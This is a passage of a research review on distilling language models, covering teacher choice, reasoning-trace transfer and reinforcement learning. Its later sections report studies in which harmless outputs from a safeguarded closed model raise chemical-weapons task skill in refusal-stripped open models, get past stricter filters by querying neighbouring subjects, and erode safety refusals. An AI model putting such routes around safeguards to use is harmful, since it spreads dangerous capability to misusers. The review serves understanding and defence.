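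Where one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students matched or beat the other's at every student size, mostly because it supplied more correct solutions. On the bracket task, the two teachers' students finished 18.5 points apart on average. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used only problems that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 0.25 points. Averaged over all 15 tasks, though, students of the 72-billion-parameter teacher scored only half a point higher than students of the 14-billion-parameter teacher. These are single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the counts of tasks with and without a capacity gap are rough.

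Student models can get worse at office work as well as maths. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) trained a Qwen model on a mix of its own successful runs and a stronger agent's, using the same surrounding software. The model's success rate fell from 78.0% to 63.1%. It got worse on all seven tasks, with a drop of 29.9 points on payroll auditing.

### Choosing a teacher

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of teachers in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*. They had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 maths problems, trained five base models on each set of solutions, and repeated the procedure three times. The table gives some of the average scores on four maths tests.

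| Teacher (parameters) | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B student | Qwen-3-4B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | LLaMA-3.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion) | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking (4 billion) | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B (32 billion) | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 |

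Qwen-3-30B-Thinking scored highest of the 11 teachers, at 92.3, but was not the best teacher for any of the five students. The two weakest teachers were never the best either, so strength still matters somewhat. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models were worse teachers than their strength would suggest, which Yang and colleagues attribute to reasoning patterns unfamiliar to the students.

They also found a way to predict which text will suit a student. For each token in a teacher's solution, they record its rank among the student's guesses and its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the student gave it. Then they divide the average rank by the average surprisal. A low ratio means that the student probably would not have written the text itself but ranked most of the tokens high among its guesses. Across the five students, the ratio tracked the final scores closely, with an average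 rank correlation of 0.86. A distiller could use the ratio on a closed model, because it requires only the teacher's text and the student's probabilities.

Other teams have also found that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues got better maths results with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1 (71.6% against 64.8%), even though R1 beat QwQ by 23 points on one science test. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, found that the top performer wasn't necessarily the best teacher for computer tasks. The best teacher can even change between stages of training the same model. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral got better small models by using its weaker teacher in pretraining, the first stage, and its stronger one in later stages.

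This reduces the value of access to the best closed model, since a cheaper or openly available one may be as good a teacher. The reduction is smaller in fields where the other models are all poor. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, gives the example of research-level physics, where American developers are far ahead and their models' solutions could give a student model a start that other teachers can't.

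### Four things that affect transfer

**Student size.** Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, gave student models the first quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution and tested whether they could finish it. The average success rate rose from 71.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 91.9% at 4 billion. Part of that rise must occur because larger models solve more of the problems unaided, so the rise is an upper estimate of how much size helps a student follow its teacher.

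**What the base model already knows** can matter more than its size. Trained on the same R1 solutions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 student in the table scored 55.8, while the LLaMA student, twice as large, scored 28.1. These are final scores rather than gains, so they measure how strong each student ended up more than how much the teacher contributed. The final score matters more to a distiller who wants a strong model.

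**Match between training prompts and the test.** Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of practice tasks, with 10,000 recorded runs from each. Training on one set of software-repair tasks took an 8-billion-parameter student to 32.3% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real code, but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of command-line work. Training on questions from a computer-help forum gave 13.3% on SWE-Bench and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. The final 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 100,000 examples, rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench but from 28.9% to 32.4% on another programming test. The same model also rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on a medical-records test that the team had set aside until the end, so the match need not be exact.

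**Data quality.** The correctness of the teacher's answers seems to matter far less than the choice of questions. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments and found no method of filtering out bad answers that clearly beat keeping everything, while the average score ranged from 21.6% to 38.8% depending on where the programming questions came from. Taking 16 answers to each question was also a good way to enlarge a dataset. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that students learned more from teachers that reasoned explicitly than from larger or more accurate ones that did not. Chaganti's news experiment compared a reasoning and a non-reasoning teacher of the same size, both of which supplied only final answers. The non-reasoning teacher's student was no better than the untrained model.

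### From academic experiments to a company's pipeline

Most of these experiments fine-tune a small model once and then test it, while companies that build leading models do much more training afterwards. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning on perhaps a million prompts as the first step, followed by generating and filtering more data and then by extensive reinforcement learning. Further training might erase a distilled student's lead, or it might build on an early gain that looked small. Guha and colleagues didn't study data for reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage to an 8-billion-parameter model, and it beat their best model trained by fine-tuning alone, but they worked at a much smaller scale than a company would. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability.

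In some respects the experiments probably understate what a company could get. Its base model may be far larger and contain much more knowledge. A company can also test more training recipes. Each of Raoof and colleagues' small comparisons took 160 GPU-hours to train, which is a lot for a university but very little for a company with thousands of chips. An average over academic attempts includes many recipes that a company would try once and discard.

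In another respect, these experiments overstate what distillation through an API can achieve. The reasoning experiments relied mainly on open-weight teachers such as R1 and QwQ, which show their full reasoning traces, while closed developers usually hide or summarise theirs. Instead of distilling a closed model, a company could also use an open-weight teacher or spend the same money and chips on reinforcement learning. The benefit of API access is therefore the difference between the model a company builds with the closed model's outputs and the one it would have built without them, and none of these experiments measures that difference.

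## Distilling reasoning skills learned by reinforcement learning

Developers of closed models hide reasoning traces because the traces show what a model has learned by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may need millions of attempts to find a good method for working through hard problems. It then writes out that method in every answer, where a student model can imitate it.

### How trial and error produces a trace worth copying

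*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its open-weight reasoning model, gives an unusually full account of this process. DeepSeek took a base model with 671 billion parameters and set it maths, programming and logic questions with checkable answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program scored them, mainly for correctness, and the training procedure compared each attempt with the others in its group:

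Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of the words in that attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

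Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute on hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16. A student model can learn from a teacher's worked solution immediately, even if it would almost never have found the solution itself.

DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model made about 5.3 million attempts in total. The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its traces, and "wait" became frequent only after step 8,000. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 itself took another 41,000. DeepSeek puts the total cost at $294,000, excluding the base model.

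DeepSeek used a partly trained version of R1 to solve a large set of problems, kept the correct solutions, and removed those with reasoning that was hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned its original base model on this collection. The resulting model scored 78.1% on the AIME before any further reinforcement learning, compared with 74.0% for the version that had written the solutions and 79.8% for the finished R1. Supervised fine-tuning on text was therefore enough to transfer all of this maths skill, at least between models with the same size and base.

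### DeepSeek's distilled students

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on the same 800,000 examples (about 4.3 billion tokens), with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives their scores in percent. The LiveCodeBench test consists of programming-contest problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
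| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Hu and colleagues measured the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model at 16.8% on the AIME and 34.9% on GPQA. From those starting points, the student closed about 89% of the gap to R1 in maths and 74% in science. These percentages are approximate, because the two teams may have tested the models differently. The student is also closer in size to its teacher than it appears in the table, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token.

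Reasoning skills transferred unevenly to the smallest student. It beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AIME, where they scored 9.3% and 16.0%. But on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 33.8%, while they scored 49.9% and 65.0%. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis of whether developers with less computing power can compete, Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

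These results date from January 2025, and other models of the same size have since overtaken the students. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), published that December, reports that the 32-billion-parameter R1 student scored 70.3% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for high-school students. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 80.8% and its Qwen3-VL-32B 86.3%, both above the score DeepSeek had reported for R1 itself. The AIME is no longer very informative about the best models, which developers now also compare on harder material, such as the research-level physics problems in CritPt.

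### From a thousand traces to two million

Other projects have used widely varying numbers of traces. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the fewest in *s1*, which is a true case of API distillation. They used Google's closed Gemini Flash Thinking model, whose API showed its reasoning at the time, to generate reasoning traces and answers for 59,000 questions. They removed the questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then chose 1,000 difficult ones across 50 subject areas.

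| Project | Teacher | Examples | Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 26.7 → 50.0 | 49.0 → 56.6 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.0 → 69.0 | 24.6 → 53.7 |
| Olmo 3, imitation stage | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 2.27 million | Olmo 3, 7 billion | 69.6 afterwards | 45.8 afterwards |
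| Olmo 3, imitation stage | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 million | Olmo 3, 32 billion | 73.5 afterwards | 55.7 afterwards |

Fine-tuning the s1 student took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. This closed 70% of the gap between the student's original AIME score and Gemini's 60.0%, even though only 53.6% of the solutions it learned from were correct. Making the student continue reasoning each time it would have stopped raised its score to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The choice of questions mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 examples didn't substantially improve the score, while choosing 1,000 by cruder methods, such as at random, lowered it by about 30 points on average.

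Guha and colleagues found that their smaller student kept improving with more data. Successive versions of their 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.7% on the 2025 AIME after training on 17,000 examples, 25.3% after 114,000, 38.7% after about 1 million and 53.3% after 1.2 million. The recipe also improved between versions, so the extra data explains only part of the rise.

The difference between these findings is probably due to the student model. Training on Bespoke-Stratos, a set of 17,000 R1 traces, raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from about 27% to 63.3%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same set scored 14.3%, compared with 15.0% before the training. The larger model seems to have needed only to be shown how to use what it already knew, while the smaller one needed many more examples. A distiller with a strong base model could therefore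 improve it substantially with too few queries for a provider to notice.

Guha and colleagues' final model also beat the 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had published only five months earlier, by an average of 12.4 points across twelve tests. Outsiders had distilled a better student than R1's developer had, even though they used an open-weight teacher weaker than R1.

### Reinforcement learning on the same small model

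A developer could also run reinforcement learning directly on the small model, without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two approaches on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

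DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run was not unusually weak, since its AIME score is near the top of the range for the three comparable models that Hu and colleagues examined.

Smaller models did even worse with reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's early experiments on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, it brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had trained for mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3%. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%, though it was built on a newer maths model.

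The distilled student also depends on reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek ran on a much larger model. A large model finds correct solutions more often, so more of its groups of attempts contain a success to learn from. The comparison therefore shows that a small model gains more by copying a large model's solutions than by searching for its own. DeepSeek adds that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

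A developer can also distill a model and then apply reinforcement learning to it. In Guha and colleagues' results, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 42.9% on the twelve tests. Two teams applied reinforcement learning to that student, and their models averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. Guha and colleagues' own model averaged 55.3% without reinforcement learning. For a model of this size in mid-2025, a better set of traces raised scores at least as much as a round of reinforcement learning did.

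### New abilities or greater reliability

A rise from 17% to 73% on a test could mean that a student can solve problems it never could before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

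pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training improves only reliability, the trained model should do much better with one attempt, but the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* showed that one of DeepSeek's distilled models could solve problems its base model could not. The distilled model still solved many more problems when both models had 256 attempts at each one. In contrast, the paper found that reinforcement learning stays within the range of problems the base model can already solve.

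*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* attributes the wider range to new knowledge, because a student that learned only reasoning patterns did not gain that range. But that student trained only on questions the base model could already sometimes answer correctly, which excluded the hardest ones. Its failure on hard problems might be due as much to a lack of examples of how to tackle them as to a lack of facts.

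The contrast between distillation and reinforcement learning may also be overstated. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning runs extended the range of problems a model could solve. The distinction between extending a model's range and making it more reliable matters less to someone using the student than it does in theory. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is of little use unless the correct answer is easy to recognise, so a large gain in reliability can amount to a new ability in practice.

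### Unfamiliar tasks and long agent work

Some of what a student learns carries over to other subjects. Hu and colleagues' student, for example, applied what it learned in maths to science. Guha and colleagues set four tests aside until their recipe was final, and their student gained 35 to 45 points on three of them. But all three consisted of contest problems in maths and programming, which made up most of its training data. The student's score fell slightly on the fourth test, Humanity's Last Exam.

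Ettinger and colleagues tested several 7-billion-parameter models on a wider range of tasks, including ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. IFEval and IFBench measure how well a model follows exact instructions about its answer, such as which format to use.

| Model, 7 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 student | 40.2 | 26.1 | 59.6 | 16.7 |
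| OpenThoughts 3 student | 57.2 | 34.9 | 51.7 | 23.0 |
| Olmo 3 after imitation only | 57.6 | 57.9 | 77.9 | 30.0 |
| Olmo 3 after all training | 64.6 | 66.5 | 88.2 | 41.6 |

Students mostly improve at the kinds of task in their training data, so a distiller who wants a general model needs queries covering everything the model should do. The OpenThoughts student and the imitation-only version of Olmo 3 share much of their maths data and are almost equal in maths, but Olmo 3 is 23 points ahead on puzzles and 26 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Its different base model may explain part of the gap, but its examples also covered more kinds of request. In a smaller experiment, Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 instruction-following examples to 100,000 from OpenThoughts. The student's IFEval score rose from 35.7% to 70.4%, its maths score didn't change, and its score on a programming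 test fell from 35.4% to 25.0%.

A larger base model makes up for some of this. DeepSeek trained its 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students on the same examples, but the larger one scored 69.4% on ZebraLogic and the smaller one 26.1%. The larger student still scored only 23.8% on IFBench.

DeepSeek's results are weak evidence about whether distillation can teach a student to carry out long tasks with tools, because DeepSeek reported the students' scores only for maths, science and contest programming. R1 was only modestly better than its predecessor at fixing real software, at 49.2% against 42.0%, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such work, which is slow to test. A student cannot learn a skill from traces if the teacher never acquired it. Later teachers were better at long tasks with tools, and the students that Raoof and colleagues trained on recorded agent runs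 in 2026 made large gains on some computer tasks and small ones on others.

*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) points to evidence that student models also reproduce their teacher's long and unnecessary stretches of reasoning, which makes their answers more expensive to generate.

### When the developer hides the trace

A training example in *DeepSeek-R1* shows what a hidden trace would contain. The problem reduces to finding a whole number n for which √(n⁴ + 289) is also a whole number. In the trace, the model derives this formula, remarks that it seems too simple, and rechecks its steps one at a time. It then finds n = 12 and checks that the square root is 145. The solution written for the user gives the same derivation without the doubts or checks. A student trained only on that solution gets a correct argument but no example of how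 to search for one and test it.

Most experiments that could measure this loss also differ in other ways. Hong and colleagues' student gained little from fine-tuning on its teacher's answers, but their models and questions were different from those in the experiments with full traces. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) makes a direct comparison, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on recorded runs of a stronger model using websites. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on simulated websites, when its training data included the teacher's visible reasoning, and 33.6% when the data included only the actions. Most of the ability remained without the reasoning, probably because each click or search shows the student one step of the work, whereas a bare answer to a maths problem shows none.

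The visible reasoning in that experiment was also short, about 1,000 characters a passage, while R1's maths examples average about 6,000 tokens. The paper suggests that cutting the passages off before they finish may be worse than removing them, because the student model learns to stop partway through its reasoning.

The same paper offers some evidence about summaries. When the teacher was Gemini 3 Pro with a larger allowance for thinking, the student completed only 24.4% of the tasks. The researchers guess that the teacher kept more of its thinking hidden and left a more condensed account in the text. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the student trained without reasoning traces did better, at 33.6%. Either a condensed account is worse than none, or the teacher's actions differed too. Finding out would require an experiment that kept the answers the same and varied the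 reasoning trace.

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that a closed model's data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning traces. *TraceForge* (2026) cites earlier work in which student models trained on synthetic substitutes for the missing traces did better than those trained on answers alone, though results were weaker in programming. Hiding traces therefore makes imitation less effective but not useless.

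Hiding a model's reasoning traces does little to stop a distiller from having the model grade a student model's work or write practice problems. Both uses require the distiller to run reinforcement learning, so hiding the traces mainly raises the computing power and skill needed.

### Whether distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. He argues that before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning accounted for far more of the gain over the base model, so training on good outputs from a stronger model made a larger difference.

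Olmo 3 is a good test of this, because Ettinger and colleagues published the scores of their 32-billion-parameter model after each stage.

| Stage | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic | IFBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of teachers' traces | 66.2 | 70.5 | 37.0 | 55.7 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 70.7 | 74.5 | 34.4 | 57.6 |
| 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.1 |
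| 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 80.1 | 68.1 | 56.7 |

Imitation had nearly reached its limit after the first stage, and further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3-32B lowered the student model's scores. The traces helped again when the team paired each with a worse answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and trained the student to prefer the better one. Reinforcement learning was still helping when the team ran out of computing power and stopped at 2,300 steps. Most of that power went into the student's own attempts, with 20 groups of GPUs generating answers while 8 updated the weights.

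Imitation's contribution varied by skill. The older Qwen2.5-32B, which was not trained to reason at length, scored 13.4% on the 2025 AIME. If Olmo 3 would have started from roughly that score, imitation supplied about four fifths of its final gain in maths. On IFBench, nearly half of the final score came after imitation. The GPQA score hardly changed after the first stage, which suggests that this reinforcement learning added little scientific knowledge.

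Lambert's argument therefore holds for the later stages of training, but the early ones still matter a great deal. Starting from a distilled model may even make the later stages more productive. Hu and colleagues' distilled student solved far more AIME problems within eight attempts than its base model did. In reinforcement learning, it would therefore learn from more of its practice questions, because there would be many fewer on which every attempt failed.

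When the teacher's developer does more reinforcement learning, a distiller also has more to copy. DeepSeek's fine-tuned base model matched R1-Zero on the AIME without repeating R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. If a closed developer spends a hundred times as much on such training, its model's reasoning traces should become more valuable, provided they show what the model has learned. At the same time, the distiller's own reinforcement learning can account for a larger share of the final score.

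Developers with access to a teacher's weights are also moving to a form of distillation that outsiders can't easily copy. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each word of the student's own attempts, as a core technique in the later stages of training. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, describes how its developers first trained seven specialist models. They then had one general student attempt tasks in each field, with the matching specialist as its teacher and no reward for correct answers. For each word y that the student wrote, they needed only log q(y) from the teacher, where q(y) is the probability the teacher gives that word. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two models, which is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over the student's attempts, where p(y) is the student's own probability.

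A text-only API does not supply that number, so an outsider has to do more of the later training without the teacher. Epoch AI expects that developers with less computing power will have to build their own practice environments and run reinforcement learning in them, even if they distil heavily from a stronger model.

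## Dangerous skills and missing safeguards

The skills in these experiments, such as competition maths and bug fixing, are mostly harmless. Developers of closed models also worry about dangerous skills, such as making chemical weapons, and train their models to refuse requests for help with them. But a distiller may not need to make such requests, because harmless answers in a neighbouring subject might teach a student model much of the same skill.

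### A test with chemical weapons tasks

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, measured how much skill a student model can gain this way. An open-weight model will attempt a dangerous task once someone has removed its refusals, but it may be bad at chemistry. A safeguarded closed model is better at chemistry but refuses dangerous tasks. The researchers used the closed model to train the open-weight one.

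The researchers collected answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about roughly 5,000 harmless compounds, after screening out any that might be useful for weapons. They then fine-tuned four open-weight models on these answers, using versions that other people had already altered not to refuse. Each student model attempted eight chemical weapons tasks that Anthropic researchers had earlier used to test Claude's filters. The study reports each student's performance gap recovered, where 0% is the student's score before training and 100% is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals bypassed.

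| Student | Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Chemistry textbooks | −4.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Textbooks rewritten as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

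Student models trained on their own answers gained little or got worse. The improvement therefore depended on a stronger teacher, and more chemistry text did not replace one.

The 71.1% still measures how close the student came to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not to Claude 4 Opus. On one task the student went well past the older model, at about 180%. An open-weight model that nobody has updated can thus become more dangerous when a better closed model goes on sale.

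Refusals did make some difference. The researchers bypassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and collected answers about chemical weapons, leaving out the agents that appeared in the test. A student trained on these answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, while one trained on comparable harmless answers recovered 33.7%. (That is lower than the table's 38.8% because the researchers generated the questions differently to make the two sets match.) If Claude had refused every dangerous request, a distiller would have lost about a third of the gain.

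Stricter filters did not remove the rest. The researchers tested a demonstration system whose filters refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions. They gathered 4,035 harmless answers from it on other subjects that draw on similar knowledge. A student model trained on those answers recovered 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for one trained on harmless chemistry answers from an unfiltered Claude model.

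### Grading instructions that nobody followed

These percentages come from grading written instructions, so they depend on how accurate the grading was. The researchers first counted technical keywords, as in the earlier tests of Claude's filters. By that measure, the 70-billion-parameter student recovered 61.5%. But when the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, the keyword score detected only 10.5% of the mistakes. This is a serious weakness in chemistry, where one wrong detail can ruin a procedure.

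In their main method, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the student's answer by comparing it with several reference answers on three or four parts of each task. It checks whether the details are accurate and the steps make sense together. Scores run from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

To check the grader, chemical weapons specialists compared 120 pairs of answers. The grader matched the specialists' choice 88% of the time, and the keyword count 75%. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched it 72% of the time, so the researchers also took care to keep the answers similar in length.

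Agreement about which of two answers is better does not show that the better one would work. The specialists judged only four of the eight tasks. The grader also missed about half of the planted mistakes, and its reference answers, which came from language models, may have been wrong.

Closing 100% of the gap also means only matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate check on harmless chemistry, Claude scored 2.6 and Llama 0.8, both far below the 4.6 for procedures that experts had tested and published. The experiment is good evidence that the students' answers became more like Claude's, but much weaker evidence of how close anyone would come to a working weapon.

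### How far the skill spreads between subjects

Kaunismaa and colleagues also varied the subject of the harmless answers. Answers about closely related chemistry recovered 28.6% to 33.7% of the gap. Two datasets from a different branch of chemistry recovered 7.4% and 11.2%, and answers about biology recovered 16.9%. The biology figure is inflated because one of the eight tasks mainly concerns a biological weapon.

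The answers in every subject had a similar length and layout, so the students trained on closely related chemistry must have learned more than Claude's style, but they don't seem to have learned many new facts. The researchers checked how often the student used a correct overall method on four tasks. After training, the rate rose from 0% to 11% on one, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and barely changed on the other two. Showing the untrained model 20 of the harmless answers before each task recovered 17.5%, although the researchers controlled the length of its answers less carefully. Much of the gain probably came from applying existing knowledge in more detail.

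The researchers call the sharp drop between subjects somewhat promising for defenders. If dangerous skill comes only from closely related answers, a provider could restrict answers on a narrow subject and keep the rest of the model available to everyone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is more pessimistic. The company says that in its own research, a distilled model could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology and cyber attacks even when the collected exchanges contained little about either. It argues that general reasoning ability affects performance on nearly every task, so a distiller who captures it also improves their model in areas they never targeted. Anthropic gives no figures or methods for this research and appears not to have published it separately.

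Both findings could still be correct. One reason is that a small share of a very large collection may be enough. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. If one in a thousand concerned biology, that would be 151,000 exchanges, about 30 times as many as in Kaunismaa and colleagues' main dataset.

The type of answer matters too. Kaunismaa and colleagues' main experiments used finished answers from a model that does not write a long reasoning trace first, while the distillers that Anthropic describes were trying to collect traces. Reasoning can carry over to other subjects. Hu and colleagues' student model trained only on maths problems and gained 25 points on hard science questions. Nobody has tested whether reasoning carries over as well to dangerous tasks.

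Anthropic's claim is also weaker than it sounds, because a model "can help" if it improves at all. In the chemistry experiment, even answers from a different branch of chemistry closed 7% to 11% of the gap.

The claim is more convincing for cyber attacks than for biology. Finding and exploiting a software flaw is largely a programming skill, and distillers collect a lot of programming work. A model could therefore learn much of what an attacker needs from exchanges that never mention an attack. Biology may depend more on specialised facts, which are harder to pick up from unrelated text. In slides for a conference talk, Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in knowledge-heavy fields like biology.

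A direct test would be to train a student on a closed model's maths and programming traces, with all the biology removed, and compare its dangerous biology skills before and after. The test would also need a second student, trained on traces from an open-weight teacher, to show whether the closed model added anything. Until someone publishes such a test, the chemistry experiment is the better evidence on how far dangerous skills spread, at least for small collections of ordinary answers.

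### Why safeguards stay behind

In February 2026 Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and by September it was saying that the safeguards "do not transfer". The Frontier Model Forum similarly writes that models with distilled coding skills will have learned "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training. Neither organisation published measurements with these statements, but their claims are broadly plausible.

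The developer's filters and account checks do not transfer to the student model, and a blocked request only leaves a gap in the distiller's training data. Trained-in refusals could transfer, but only if the data contains examples of them, and a dataset made up entirely of harmless requests would not train the student to refuse harmful ones. A distiller who did receive some refusals would probably discard them as failed answers.

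*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. Its teachers were trained to refuse whenever a particular trigger appeared in the input. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text mostly did not inherit this behaviour, because the text contained little sign of it. But when a teacher had been fine-tuned on a benchmark's questions, students did inherit its improved performance, even from unrelated text. A normal model's refusals resemble the triggered behaviour because they appear only when a request looks dangerous.

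Distillation can also remove refusals that a student model already had. The chemistry experiment cannot show this, because its students started without any. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, for about $12. They then tested it with 50 dangerous medical requests. The student gave unsafe replies to 86% of them, compared with 46% for the original Llama model and 66% for the teacher. Because the teacher was poorly guarded, the student could have become less safe just by copying it. The student's further 20-point increase over the teacher amounts to ten requests.

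Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found similar losses with better-guarded models. They used harmless instructions to distill small models from larger ones in the same family. The table shows how often each distilled model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

| Student | Before distillation | After, with plain-text training | After, with chat-format training |
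|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Chat format adds the special markers that models normally use to separate the user's words from their own. The researchers evaluated every student in chat format, and training in that format did more damage each time. On another test, the Gemma student's compliance rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4%.

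These students were trained partly on their teachers' probabilities, which a text-only API does not supply. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's own reference answers, also in chat format, raised HarmBench compliance for all three models as well. A model can therefore lose its refusals even without a teacher.

Distillation can make some behaviours worse and others better. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-trained models. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts more often (10.5% against 4.9%), but leaked personal information less often in one privacy test designed to extract it (49.7% against 96.5%).

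### Traits hidden in harmless data

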